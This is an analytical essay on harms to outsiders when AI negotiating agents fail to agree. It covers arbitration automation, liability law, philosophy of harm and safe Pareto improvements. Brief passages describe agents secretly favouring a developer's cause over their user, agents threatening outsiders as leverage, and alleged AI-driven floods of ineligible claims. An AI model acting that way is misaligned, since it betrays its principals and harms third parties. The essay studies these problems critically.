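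The Employee Benefit Research Institute compared awards with what insurers had initially paid and left out administrative costs. It estimated a cost of $8.39 billion for 2025, or about 63 cents for every $100 that employer health plans cost (Atta 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). The American College of Emergency Physicians disputes the higher figure in *Flawed Health Affairs Analysis of Surprise Billing Process* (2026), objecting that a federal appeals court has found the in-network benchmark unlawful and that insurers' conduct drives much of the volume of disputes.

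If insurers pass these costs on, people who pay premiums become the new third parties. The Act would then have replaced large bills for a few patients with a small increase for all premium payers. That seems reasonable at 63 cents per $100, but less so if costs keep growing as they did in 2025.

### What automation does to arbitration

Automated filing may explain some of the growth in disputes. In its *Amended Complaint* (2025), Blue Cross Blue Shield Healthcare Plan of Georgia alleges that HaloMD, a company that files disputes for providers, used AI and automation to flood the system with ineligible claims. Anthem Health Plans' *Complaint* (2025) makes a similar allegation about providers whose billing manager, AGS, uses AI.

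Nobody has proved these allegations. Healthcare Dive reports that judges in California, Texas and Georgia have dismissed suits against HaloMD, and that the insurer in the Georgia case plans to appeal. According to BenefitsPRO (2026), the California judge ruled that the Act bars courts from second-guessing decisions about eligibility and awards. That dismissal therefore does not settle whether the claims were eligible.

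The evidence that AI makes smaller disputes worth pursuing is better, though it comes from a company that sells the service. Aspirion's *Turning Technology Loose on Out-of-Network Claims* says that one hospital group used to arbitrate only claims above $10,000 to $20,000, and that AI has lowered that threshold significantly. Insurers are automating too, and Fierce Healthcare's *Zelis rolls out AI solution to help payers navigate No Surprises Act* describes a product that manages disputes for them.

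A provider with an 85 per cent chance of winning pays a $15 government fee, plus the arbitrator's $600 fee if it loses, so it expects to pay $105 in fees. If preparing the case costs $400, arbitration is worthwhile only when a win would bring at least $594 more than the provider already has. If software cuts the preparation cost to $40, the threshold drops to $171. The government has also made small disputes cheaper to bring by cutting its fee, which was $115 until June 2026.

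Under the Act's own cooling-off rule, the side that brought a dispute must wait 90 days after the decision before bringing another against the same party over the same or a similar service. Arbitrators found 19 per cent of disputes ineligible in the second half of 2025, and CMS lists breaches of this rule among the most frequent reasons for ineligibility. Becker's reports in *Highmark sues HaloMD, provider group over No Surprises ‘exploitation’* that another insurer alleged HaloMD sometimes filed a new dispute on the same day as a decision.

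CMS has since added automatic checks to the filing system. A cooling-off rule for AI agents would need such checks from the start, because software can break a rule thousands of times before anyone investigates the first complaint.

A 2026 rule lets providers combine more claims in a single case, but Axios' *New surprise billing fix may not reduce disputes* (2026) suggests this may do little to reduce the backlog. A bill introduced in Congress in October 2026 would abolish arbitration from 2028 and set payments according to each insurer's median in-network rates, which would leave the two sides much less to dispute. Insurers would also have little reason to agree to pay any doctor more than the set rate, since the doctor could not expect more by staying out of the network.

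### Rules that developers write

The companies that build AI models can restrict every principal who uses them without a new law. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's guidance on how its models should behave. Two of its five values are relevant to outsiders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. An agent that knew a hospital depended on the supply contract would therefore have some reason to take the hospital into account.

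But OpenAI calls another value, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach. In an explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models should instead follow the Spec and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, the company argues, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. If the manufacturer told its agent to accept nothing below $4.52 million, the agent would probably obey unless it foresaw serious harm.

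OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) already aimed to prevent serious harm to users or others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the one it replaced in both philosophy and practice. However, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

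The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. An agent that followed this could not lie as "The Art of the Deal" was told to in the MIT competition. It could still keep its principal's limit secret and hold out for a better price, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that private limits are enough to cause breakdowns.

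A developer could go further and make its agents softer by default. This would help both principals if they both used its models and could not override the default. If they could choose a competitor's model, each would have the same reason as before to send a hard agent, and the developer would lose customers without making the hospital any safer.

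## Could outsiders make principals or developers pay?

Liability lets outsiders act after something goes wrong, whereas charges and rules need a public body or a platform to act beforehand. When the supply contract lapses, the hospital can sue one or both firms and, if it wins, make them pay for its loss. Firms that expect to lose such cases have a reason to choose different agents. No official has to estimate the harm in advance, because a court looks at the loss that occurred. But liability gives firms little reason to change agents if outsiders usually lose or never sue.

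### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a principal pays for the harm its bargaining causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. In the worked example with soft and hard agents, suppose outsiders recover their whole loss of 60 after each breakdown, and a court regards sending a hard agent as careless. Under strict liability, the two principals split the 60. Under negligence, a principal with a soft agent pays nothing, and a principal with a hard agent pays the full 60 if the other agent was soft, or 30 if both were hard.

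| Rule | Hard against hard | Soft against hard | Hard against soft | Soft against soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | 35 | 31.5 | 58.5 | 49 |
| Strict liability | 26 | 28.5 | 55.5 | 48.4 |
| Negligence | 26 | 31.5 | 52.5 | 49 |

Strict liability and negligence both have the same effect as the textbook charge, leaving one hard agent and one soft one. Under negligence, a principal facing a soft agent would prefer to send a soft one too only if damages exceeded 95. But negligence works better than strict liability when some outsiders don't sue, because a principal who sends a soft agent owes nothing. It removes one of the two hard agents as long as outsiders recover at least 39 per cent of their losses on average, while strict liability requires 58 per cent. Below those levels, both principals send hard agents, as they would with no liability.

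Strict liability works better than negligence for principals who already cooperate. The two principals who used soft agents but turned down a mediator would save another 0.6 in damages by hiring one, enough to change their decision. Under negligence they would owe nothing either way, unless a court decided that reasonable care included mediation. But strict liability for every impasse would also make firms pay when no workable deal existed.

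### What would a reasonable negotiator do?

Under a test the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. On the last day of the supply talks, the manufacturer's agent could have come down by $40,000 to meet the distributor's best offer. The hospital's real loss was $600,000, so by Hand's test, failing to make that concession was negligent if it would have raised the chance of a deal by more than about 7 percentage points.

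By the same test, the distributor's agent should have raised its offer by $40,000. If courts required such concessions, a distributor that knew this could stop at $4.41 million and wait for the manufacturer to give in, and it could demand more when the hospital stood to lose more.

A workable standard would therefore cover precautions but not the price. A court could ask whether the firm had tested its agent on contracts of this kind, whether anyone could change the agent's limit on the last day, and whether the firm warned the hospital that talks were going badly. It could also ask why a firm that could afford the old price refused a short extension at that price.

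Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, looks for a standard of care in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. Under the Restatement, agents must act with the care and competence that similar agents normally show, and those with special skills must meet a higher standard. A purpose-built negotiating agent would then face a stricter standard than a general-purpose one. Kolt worries that large developers would respond by not building specialised agents, leaving them to companies that make less safe ones.

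If most firms use agents that bargain hard, a firm could also defend itself by arguing that its agent did what similar agents normally do. Courts need not accept that defence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held a tug company liable for two barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them at the time. A firm that still used GPT-4o-mini to buy hospital supplies, despite the model's poor results in TERMS-Bench, would be in a similar position to the tug company.

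### Refusing a deal is usually lawful

A court would first ask whether the manufacturer owed the hospital a duty of care, and only then whether it had been careful. Firms are generally free to stop dealing with one another, and a customer's customer usually has no say in that decision. New York's highest court took a strict view of such duties in *Moch v. Rensselaer Water Company* (1928). A warehouse had burned down when the water pressure in the fire hydrants was too low. The court rejected the owner's claim because the water company had promised the city, not the owner, that it would supply the hydrants. The hospital's claim seems weaker still, because the manufacturer only let a contract expire, while the water company had allegedly broken one.

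Outsiders may have no legal claim even when the refusal that harmed them was illegal. New York's transit workers struck for 11 days in 1980, although state law banned strikes by public employees. Two law firms sued the unions for disrupting their business. A court dismissed their claims in 1983, partly because it found that the legislature had not meant the ban to let private parties sue for damages.

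Most writing on AI and liability is about problems other than failed bargains. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) lists four: agents that exceed their user's wishes, serve a malicious user, secretly favour the company behind them, or don't disclose whom they represent. The lapse of the supply contract is none of these, because both agents lawfully did what their principals asked and everyone knew whom they represented.

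Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are concerned that an AI system's autonomy can protect everyone behind it from liability. A user gives a lawful, general instruction, the system finds a harmful way to carry it out, and nobody intended or foresaw the result. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In the supply case this defence is weak anyway, because the manufacturer chose the limit itself and anyone can foresee that talks may fail. The distributor also knew that the hospital depended on it. The hospital's main difficulty is showing that either firm owed it a duty of care.

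### Why courts seldom compensate for lost money alone

Even if the hospital gets past that obstacle, many courts reject claims for purely economic loss, and its $700,000 bill involves no injured patient or damaged building. The leading American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). Flint and his partners had hired a steamship. While it was in dry dock, the dock company carelessly damaged its propeller, and they lost the use of the ship for two weeks. The Supreme Court held that they could recover nothing from the dock company. Justice Holmes reasoned that damaging the owners' property did not make the company liable to everyone who had a contract with the owners.

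Later judges gave fuller reasons. In 1985 a federal appeals court considered a collision that had spilled a toxic chemical and closed a shipping channel near New Orleans. Shipping companies, marinas, seafood restaurants and bait shops all wanted compensation. The court saw no natural limit on liability beyond physical damage, and it preferred a clear rule to arguing about foreseeability in every case. It also thought that businesses could insure their own income more easily than a shipowner could insure against the losses of so many strangers.

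Another argument for the rule is economic. When a restaurant closes, much of its loss is pecuniary because its customers go to other restaurants, so making the shipowner pay for all of it would overstate the harm. But the rule separates physical from economic loss, not real from pecuniary loss, so it blocks the hospital's claim for its real loss of $600,000 as well as for the $100,000 it overpaid another seller.

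Some courts are more generous. In 1985, New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue a railway after a chemical leak at a nearby rail yard forced the airline to evacuate its terminal. The court allowed the claim because the railway had particular reason to expect harm to an identifiable group. A hospital on the distributor's delivery list might also qualify in New Jersey. But in 2019, California's highest court rejected claims from businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. Legislatures can also make exceptions, and since 1990 federal law has allowed claims for profits lost because of an oil spill.

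### Two agents, and many small losses

The hospital must also prove that the firm it sues caused the loss. It is usually no defence that the other firm could have saved the contract, because a harm can have more than one cause. If reruns of the talks show that a softer agent on the manufacturer's side would have saved the contract, the manufacturer's agent was a cause, whatever the distributor's agent did. When both firms were careless, some American states let the victim collect the full loss from either one, which can then seek a contribution from the other. Elsewhere each firm pays only its own share, and the hospital bears the share of a firm that is bankrupt or out of reach.

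If neither firm was careless, nobody would owe the hospital anything under negligence law for the bargaining failures that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be unavoidable.

Reid and colleagues describe another kind of harm, which results from many individually reasonable actions and has no decisive contributor for a victim to sue. Suppose a hospital can cope with three lapsed contracts in a month, but five lapse and its operating theatres close. Had any one supplier renewed, the other four lapses would still have closed the theatres, so each supplier can truthfully say that its own lapse made no difference. Courts sometimes hold every contributor liable in such cases, as when two fires merge before they reach a house, but a supplier is liable in negligence only if it was careless.

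The report by Reid and colleagues leaves the legal question to lawyers. It suggests that organisations assign accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor later. A platform for medical supplies could adapt this by admitting only principals who accept responsibility for a fixed share of the harm from any lapse.

Often nobody will sue even when they have a valid claim. The Los Angeles transit strike cost drivers roughly $100 million in delays. If five million drivers bore that loss, each lost $20 on average, less than a lawyer would charge for advice. A class action can combine such claims, but each driver lost a different amount of time, and few could prove how much.

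### When a neutral firm can sue

American labour law gives some outsiders a right to damages. A union commits an unlawful secondary boycott when, for example, it disrupts a neutral employer's business to win a dispute with another employer. Since 1947, anyone whose business suffers from such a boycott has been able to sue the union in federal court, even for purely economic losses.

ICTSI Oregon, which ran the container terminal at the Port of Portland, used this right against the longshore workers' union. The union wanted the port to give its members the work of plugging in refrigerated containers, the equivalent of about two jobs, and slowed work at the terminal to pressure it. In 2019 a jury awarded ICTSI $93.6 million. The judge found that the evidence supported only about $19 million, and in 2024, after filing for bankruptcy, the union settled for $20.5 million.

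The right works because Congress defined the wrongful act and because the neutral firm's losses are often large enough to justify a lawsuit. But it doesn't cover the harm that an ordinary strike does to bystanders. By analogy, the hospital would have a claim if the manufacturer's agent had withheld the manufacturer's other products to make the hospital put pressure on the distributor, but not when the fluid ran out merely because the talks failed.

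A similar right against firms would still be useful. A capable agent may discover that threatening its opponent's customers works, and the threats would appear in its messages. A ban on deliberately using outsiders as leverage would let firms refuse a bad price, and courts would not have to decide how hard an agent may bargain.

### Who should answer?

An agent's hardness can come from the user who instructs it, the firm that deploys it, or the developer that trained its model. Kolt warns against simply borrowing the rules for human agents. Under those rules, liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much the principal controls the agent, so a firm could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The evidence includes access to safety tests and the power to change the agent's design. Kolt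 also draws on the rule that principals are liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. That rule fits the choice of a negotiating agent well.

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software should not count as a legal agent, because companies would use that status to limit their own liability. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount. The airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

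Desai and Riedl also criticise Kolt for neglecting third parties, whom agency law protects. But by third parties they mainly mean people who deal directly with the agent. When the manufacturer's agent bargains, the third party is the distributor, which needs to know whether the agent's promises bind the manufacturer. The hospital made no contract with the agent, and if the bargaining fails, there is no new contract to enforce.

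Under Kolt's test, the deploying firm should usually be liable first. It can test the agent and change its limits, and it is more likely than the developer to know which customers depend on the deal. An individual who uses a platform's ready-made agent to haggle over a car lacks both the information and the money, so the platform should be liable unless the user deliberately set the agent to bargain harder. The developer should be liable when the fault lies in the model, for instance if it ignores an instruction to accept any price above $4.4 million, or when the developer hid poor test results. If developers had to pay for every breakdown, careful customers would end up paying for careless customers' choices.

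Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes much of the protection that Mukherjee and Chang describe. But defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and the statute creates no new duty to outsiders.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, that they place on the market after 9 December 2026. Blycha and colleagues note that a court must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it is defective. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data, so the hospital could not claim under the directive. An injured patient would have to show that the agent was less safe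 than people are entitled to expect, which is difficult if it bargained exactly as its principal wanted. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove.

### Physical harm from an interrupted service

Liability is most likely when a breakdown physically injures someone who relied on a promised service. Suppose the distributor had promised to keep the hospital supplied in emergencies, then stopped without warning when its own talks failed, and a patient died for lack of fluid. The economic loss rule would not apply, and American courts often impose a duty on firms that take on a service they should know others need for their safety.

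Without such an undertaking, even an outsider who is injured may be unable to recover damages. During New York City's blackout of 1977, a 77-year-old tenant fell on the dark basement stairs of his building. A jury in another case had already found the electricity company grossly negligent. But the landlord, not the tenant, had the contract for lighting the stairs, and New York's highest court rejected the tenant's claim against the company in 1985, partly because it feared making the company liable to millions of people.

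Statistical harm is even harder to prove in an individual case. Nurses' strikes in New York account for only about one in six deaths among patients admitted during the strikes, according to Gruber and Kleiner's figures. A family normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the death, so every family would lose if it relied on these figures alone.

Outsiders also can't recover their losses from many of the largest breakdowns, because courts generally won't order legislators to compensate the public for failing to pass a budget, or governments to compensate a neighbouring country's exporters for failing to make peace.

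### Insurance and public enforcement

If courts held principals liable, insurers could set premiums according to which agent a firm uses. In the earlier medical-supply example, insurance priced at the expected harm would cost a firm $2,450 per negotiation with GLM-5.1 and $350 with Claude Opus 4.6, excluding administrative costs. The $2,100 difference equals the design charge, but no public body would have to set it. Insurance would also not require the firm to set aside the whole sum in advance, as a forfeitable deposit would.

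This works only if premiums depend on the agent's record. A firm that pays the same premium for any agent has less reason to choose a soft one than a firm with no insurance. Insurers are also wary. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless firms could manage and insure the risk. They promote their own registry of AI systems as part of the answer, but insurers of supply contracts may need failure rates more.

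The hospital could buy insurance, as the judges in the New Orleans case recommended. But standard cover for a supplier's failure usually requires physical damage, such as a fire at the supplier's factory, and a lapsed contract involves none. If the hospital did find a policy that covered its loss, it would be compensated, but the two firms would still have no reason to change their agents.

Public enforcement can help where individual losses are too small or too uncertain for a private suit, because one authority can act for everyone and rely on the total harm. California's attorney general sued the developer OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case concerns cyberattacks, and an authority that sued over a failed negotiation would still have to identify a law that the principals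 had broken.

A regulator can also order compensation without a lawsuit. When a cable company and a broadcaster fail to renew their contract, subscribers lose the channel. In January 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that cable and satellite companies give subscribers a rebate in such cases. Each subscriber would get a few dollars without having to prove anything. But only the cable or satellite company would pay. Failing to renew would cost that company more than before while the broadcaster's costs stayed the same, so the broadcaster could hold out for a higher price.

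## Does restricting principals wrong them?

A charge, a rule or a court judgment could prevent more harm than it causes and still treat principals unfairly. Principals might object that they have a right to refuse a deal, that nobody may make them give way for a stranger's benefit, and that their agents owe loyalty only to them.

### The freedom to refuse

Freedom of contract includes the freedom to refuse a contract. If the law required the manufacturer's agent to accept any price above $4.4 million, the distributor could take nearly all of the surplus. Putting the same duty on both agents would hardly help, because the price would then depend on which agent first made an offer that the other had to accept.

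*Omissions, Acts, and the Duty to Rescue* (2017) links this freedom to a wider principle, arguing that people generally have no duty to rescue others, for the same reason that nobody may appropriate their bodies or property for the general good. The manufacturer could say that a $600,000 charge for refusing to sell effectively appropriates its fluid, since the charge is three times what the two firms together could gain from the deal.

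The argument is stronger for people than for companies, because forcing nurses to work takes control of their bodies, while forcing a manufacturer to sell costs its owners money. Businesses have also never had complete freedom to refuse customers, since the common law has long required innkeepers and carriers to serve any traveller who can pay.

The power to walk away also protects the weaker side, as the right to strike shows. A hospital can easily replace one nurse who turns down a 2 per cent raise, but not 253 who turn it down together. Strikes work partly by harming outsiders, because stranded passengers and worried patients press the employer to settle. If unions had to pay for that harm, they would lose much of their leverage, and employers could offer less.

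Even so, some defenders of the right to strike accept limits on it. The supervisory bodies of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, allow governments to ban strikes that would endanger life, safety or health. This covers hospitals but not transport in general, so the $100 million cost to drivers from the Los Angeles strike would not be enough to justify a ban. The supervisory bodies also expect workers to get something in return for losing the right to strike, such as quick and impartial arbitration. A public body could treat principals the same way, removing their power to walk away only where a breakdown would put people in danger. In any case, a large manufacturer has a weaker claim to that power than a union does, because it doesn't need protection from a small distributor.

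### Harming and failing to help

The usual reply to this objection comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that society may compel competent adults only to prevent harm to others. By this reasoning, society may restrict the firms if failed bargains harm the hospital. But the manufacturer can answer that it didn't harm the hospital and only stopped helping it.

*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings of Mill's harm principle. On the first, society may interfere only with conduct that causes harm. On the second, it may interfere with any conduct, including a refusal to help, if doing so prevents harm. The article argues that Mill would restrict more than the immediate cause of a harm. For instance, he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, even though other people would commit any crimes that followed. He would also compel people to testify in court and to carry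 out easy rescues.

The second reading covers the two firms, but also many other people. The seller that charged the hospital $100,000 above the usual price could have reduced the hospital's loss by charging less, and a neighbouring hospital with fluid to spare could have reduced it too. Mill thought society should hold people responsible for harm they do as a rule, but for harm they fail to prevent only as an exception, in clear and grave cases.

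Mill also did not think that harm always justifies interference. *On Liberty* points out that people with legitimate aims often cause others loss, or deprive them of something they had reasonable hopes of getting, as happened to the hospital. According to *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Mill regarded the losses of unsuccessful competitors as real harms that society does better to leave alone. On that reading, the harm principle permits a public body to consider a charge on breakdowns, but the body must still show that the charge would do more good than harm.

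Whether a failed deal counts as a harm also depends on what we compare it with. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) defends comparing it with what would otherwise have happened. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. If Batman would otherwise have handed them over, he harms Robin slightly by changing his mind. By this test, the manufacturer harmed the hospital if a softer agent would have saved the contract. But Hanna separates whether an act is harmful from how strong the reasons against it are, so Batman may still keep the clubs even if doing so harms Robin.

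### Two towns

Suppose a water company has supplied Easton for twenty years and has never supplied Weston, a town of the same size in the next valley. In the same month, the company's agent fails to renew a contract with Easton's distributor and fails to agree a first contract with Weston's. Both towns must now bring in water by lorry, which costs each town $1 million a year more than the company's water would have.

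Compared with last year, Easton is $1 million worse off and Weston has lost nothing, because it was already using lorries. Compared with what would have happened if the agents had agreed, each town has lost $1 million. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that we can also harm people by denying them what is due to them, even if they end up no worse off than before. To apply Raz's view here, we would need to know whether either town is entitled to the company's water.

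Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) leads to the same problem. For Feinberg, the harm principle covers only setbacks to people's interests that also wrong them. This explains why a shopkeeper has no complaint when a better shop takes their customers. But it also means we can't use the harm principle to settle whether the company may stop supplying Easton until we have decided whether stopping would wrong the town.

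The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Jeff McMahan's test for whether people who withdraw aid do harm or merely allow it. They merely allow harm if they provided the aid themselves and it either needs more from them to continue or has not yet taken effect. Someone who phones an accountant to stop a donation to a poor village therefore only allows the villagers to die. An enemy who pulls away a firefighter's net while a man is falling towards it kills him. The water company provided Easton's supply and has to keep pumping every day, so by this test it merely allows harm in both towns.

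The answer may change if Easton filled in its wells because the company had promised a permanent supply. The company would then have withdrawn its own help and also led the town to give up a protection that didn't belong to the company. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, whose work the encyclopedia also covers, hold that people should sacrifice more to avoid removing a protection than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. On this view, the company would owe more to Easton than to Weston, but less than if it had poisoned Easton's wells.

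Some laws already protect this kind of reliance. For example, an American railway generally needs a federal board's permission to abandon a line, even though nobody had to build it. But a company may never start serving a town if it expects trouble when it wants to leave, which would be bad for Weston. A notice period reduces this problem. If the company has to give two years' notice, Easton has time to dig new wells, and the company knows its obligation from the start.

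Weston may have a claim of its own if it has no other source of water and people are in danger. *Feinberg and the Failure to Act* (2005) reports Feinberg's conclusion that the criminal law may punish a bystander for failing to rescue a stranger in serious peril when the rescue would have been easy. Common-law courts, however, have traditionally imposed no duty to rescue unless the two people have a special relationship, as Weinrib explains in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (1980).

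When bargaining breaks down, a party can seem to have passed up a very easy rescue. In the supply example, the distributor had offered the manufacturer $4.48 million. Accepting would have saved the hospital's supply and left the manufacturer $80,000 better off than letting the contract lapse.

But being always ready to rescue is a greater burden than a single rescue, because an agent that always gives way when patients are at risk will get worse terms in many negotiations that would have succeeded anyway. In the worked example, a principal that sends a soft agent instead of a hard one against a soft opponent gets 9.5 less per bargain on average. Most breakdowns put nobody in serious danger. Feinberg's argument therefore supports restrictions on bargaining over medical supplies or a town's only water, but not on bargaining over office chairs.

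### Loyalty and its limits

Even a principal that accepts some duty to outsiders may object to an agent that decides for itself when to honour that duty. If the manufacturer's agent gives up $40,000 to protect the hospital, it is spending the manufacturer's money on someone else. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. It finds the same model at two prices and buys the more expensive one, because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training favours this cause. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

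Riedl and Desai make an exception where loyalty would mean breaking the law, so an agent that bargains softly because the law requires it would not be disloyal. An agent that bargains softly because its developer cares about hospitals might be.

Lawyers have long combined loyalty to clients with duties to other people. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, on which most states base their own, lawyers may not lie to a court or help a client commit fraud. They may reveal a client's secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. People still trust lawyers to represent them, partly because the lawyer on the other side has the same duties.

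However, the model rules leave the decision to settle with the client. A lawyer may tell a client that holding out will hurt other people, but must then follow the client's decision. Lawyers may not lie about important facts, but they can hide how much the client would accept. The comparison therefore supports requiring AI agents to be honest, or letting them warn a hospital whose patients are in danger, but not letting them make concessions on their own initiative. Before letting the contract lapse, an agent that followed the lawyers' example would tell the manufacturer about the hospital and ask what to do.

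Developers could also tell users about a restriction in advance. If the manufacturer knows that an agent may accept up to $45,000 less to avoid a shortage and chooses it over agents that would not, the manufacturer has agreed to the restriction and can't complain of betrayal. Saying only that the agent "considers wider effects" would not be enough, because the manufacturer could not tell when the agent would concede or how much that might cost.

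If the law restricts every agent, disclosing the restriction still prevents deception, but the manufacturer can't choose an unrestricted agent instead. The restriction then has to be justified by the harm it prevents, because the manufacturer never consented to it. The distributor may also learn of the restriction, which would give it a reason to hold out for the $45,000. A rule against lying is safer to publish, since knowing about it doesn't help an opponent extract a concession.

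### Ranking restrictions by the freedom they cost

The remedies differ widely in how much they take away from a principal. The table runs roughly from the least restrictive to the most.

| Restriction | What the principal can still do |
| --- | --- |
| An optional mediator or procedure | Ignore it |
| A duty to warn outsiders, or to keep someone on call who can change the agent's limit | Use any agent and refuse any price |
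| A ban on lying, or on using outsiders as leverage | Bargain hard by other means |
| A charge for hard agents or for breakdowns | Use a hard agent and refuse any price, but pay for it |
| A ban on hard agents | Bargain hard in person |
| Binding arbitration, or an order to keep supplying | Argue over the terms, but not leave |

The order can change with the details. A large enough charge amounts to a ban, and a smaller charge is enough to shut out a small firm than a large one. A ban on hard agents would have little effect on a company with a team of trained buyers, but it could leave an individual who relies on an AI agent to face that team alone. All the restrictions in the table except those in the last row leave principals free to turn down a deal, so the objection from freedom of contract is strongest against arbitration and orders to keep supplying.

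*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a mediator to which players can hand over their moves if they choose. In a two-player game, handing over a move never leaves a player worse off than making the same move directly, even if the other player doesn't use the mediator.

### Making failure cost less

Another voluntary approach keeps both sides' demands the same and changes what happens when those demands are incompatible. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call such a change a safe Pareto improvement if it makes no party worse off, however the agents would have bargained.

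In their example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, and neither parliament can predict what the commissions will do. By default, the countries would back their demands with armies. The parliaments could instead agree in advance to send only their leaders. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the first country, then the second.

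| Outcome | With armies | With leaders only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments also tell the commissions to value a clash between leaders at −3, the same as a war. If the commissions used its true value of 1, both would always demand the desert, and a country whose rival would have backed down would get 1 instead of 2. With the instruction, the commissions face the same choices as before and should make the same demands. If each demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the only equilibrium where both behave alike, they clash one time in sixteen. Replacing war with a clash between leaders then raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1 without reducing either's bargaining power. The agreement has to bind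 both sides, because a country that secretly raised an army would get 5 and leave the other with −5.

This answers much of the autonomy objection. Both principals keep the right to refuse, nobody has to decide what a fair split would be, and each agent still works for its own side. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, has a 2026 research agenda on such improvements. In one of its examples, two AI systems bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

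People have tried something similar with strikes. In a virtual strike, staff keep working while they and their employer both give up money, much as they would in a real strike. Staff at the Italian airline Meridiana did this in 1999, working without pay while the airline gave its takings from the flights to charity. A virtual strike by nurses would keep the financial pressure on both sides without depriving patients of care. The union would lose some bargaining power, though, because the hospital would no longer face angry patients.

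The two firms in the supply example could use renegotiation, as described in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). Their agents would bargain as before. If they failed to agree, each would check privately whether last year's price was better for its principal than a lapse. If both said yes, the contract would run for another three months at that price. If last year's price was $4.5 million, each firm would gain $25,000 over those months and the hospital would keep its supply. Neither agent would have to change its final position on next year's price.

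A different technique deals with threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, his business is not damaged. If the original threat was to cut off a hospital, the substitution would spare the hospital too.

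Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of building this into language models, using 101 scenarios. A simple prompt worked much less well than training the model on examples. A three-step procedure did about as well as training and had the fewest side effects. The model checked for a substitute threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and then responded as if someone had made the ordinary threat.

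### Why the parties might not agree, and outsiders might not gain

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to use such improvements by default, but isn't certain they will. One obstacle is that each side may ask for more if failing to agree would do less harm. If the manufacturer's agent expects a three-month extension, it might hold out for $4.55 million instead of $4.52 million. The distributor would then refuse to take part unless it could verify that the extension had not changed the other agent's demands.

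The parties may also prefer different improvements. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) looked for such improvements in randomly generated games of several sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. They found more and larger improvements when players could pay each other, but payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on one, because there was more to divide.

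Commitments made too early can rule out an improvement. An agent that has bound itself to carry out a threat can't later replace it with a simulated one. Safety rules could have the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war left no human able to approve the change, the AI could not adopt a goal that would deflect threats.

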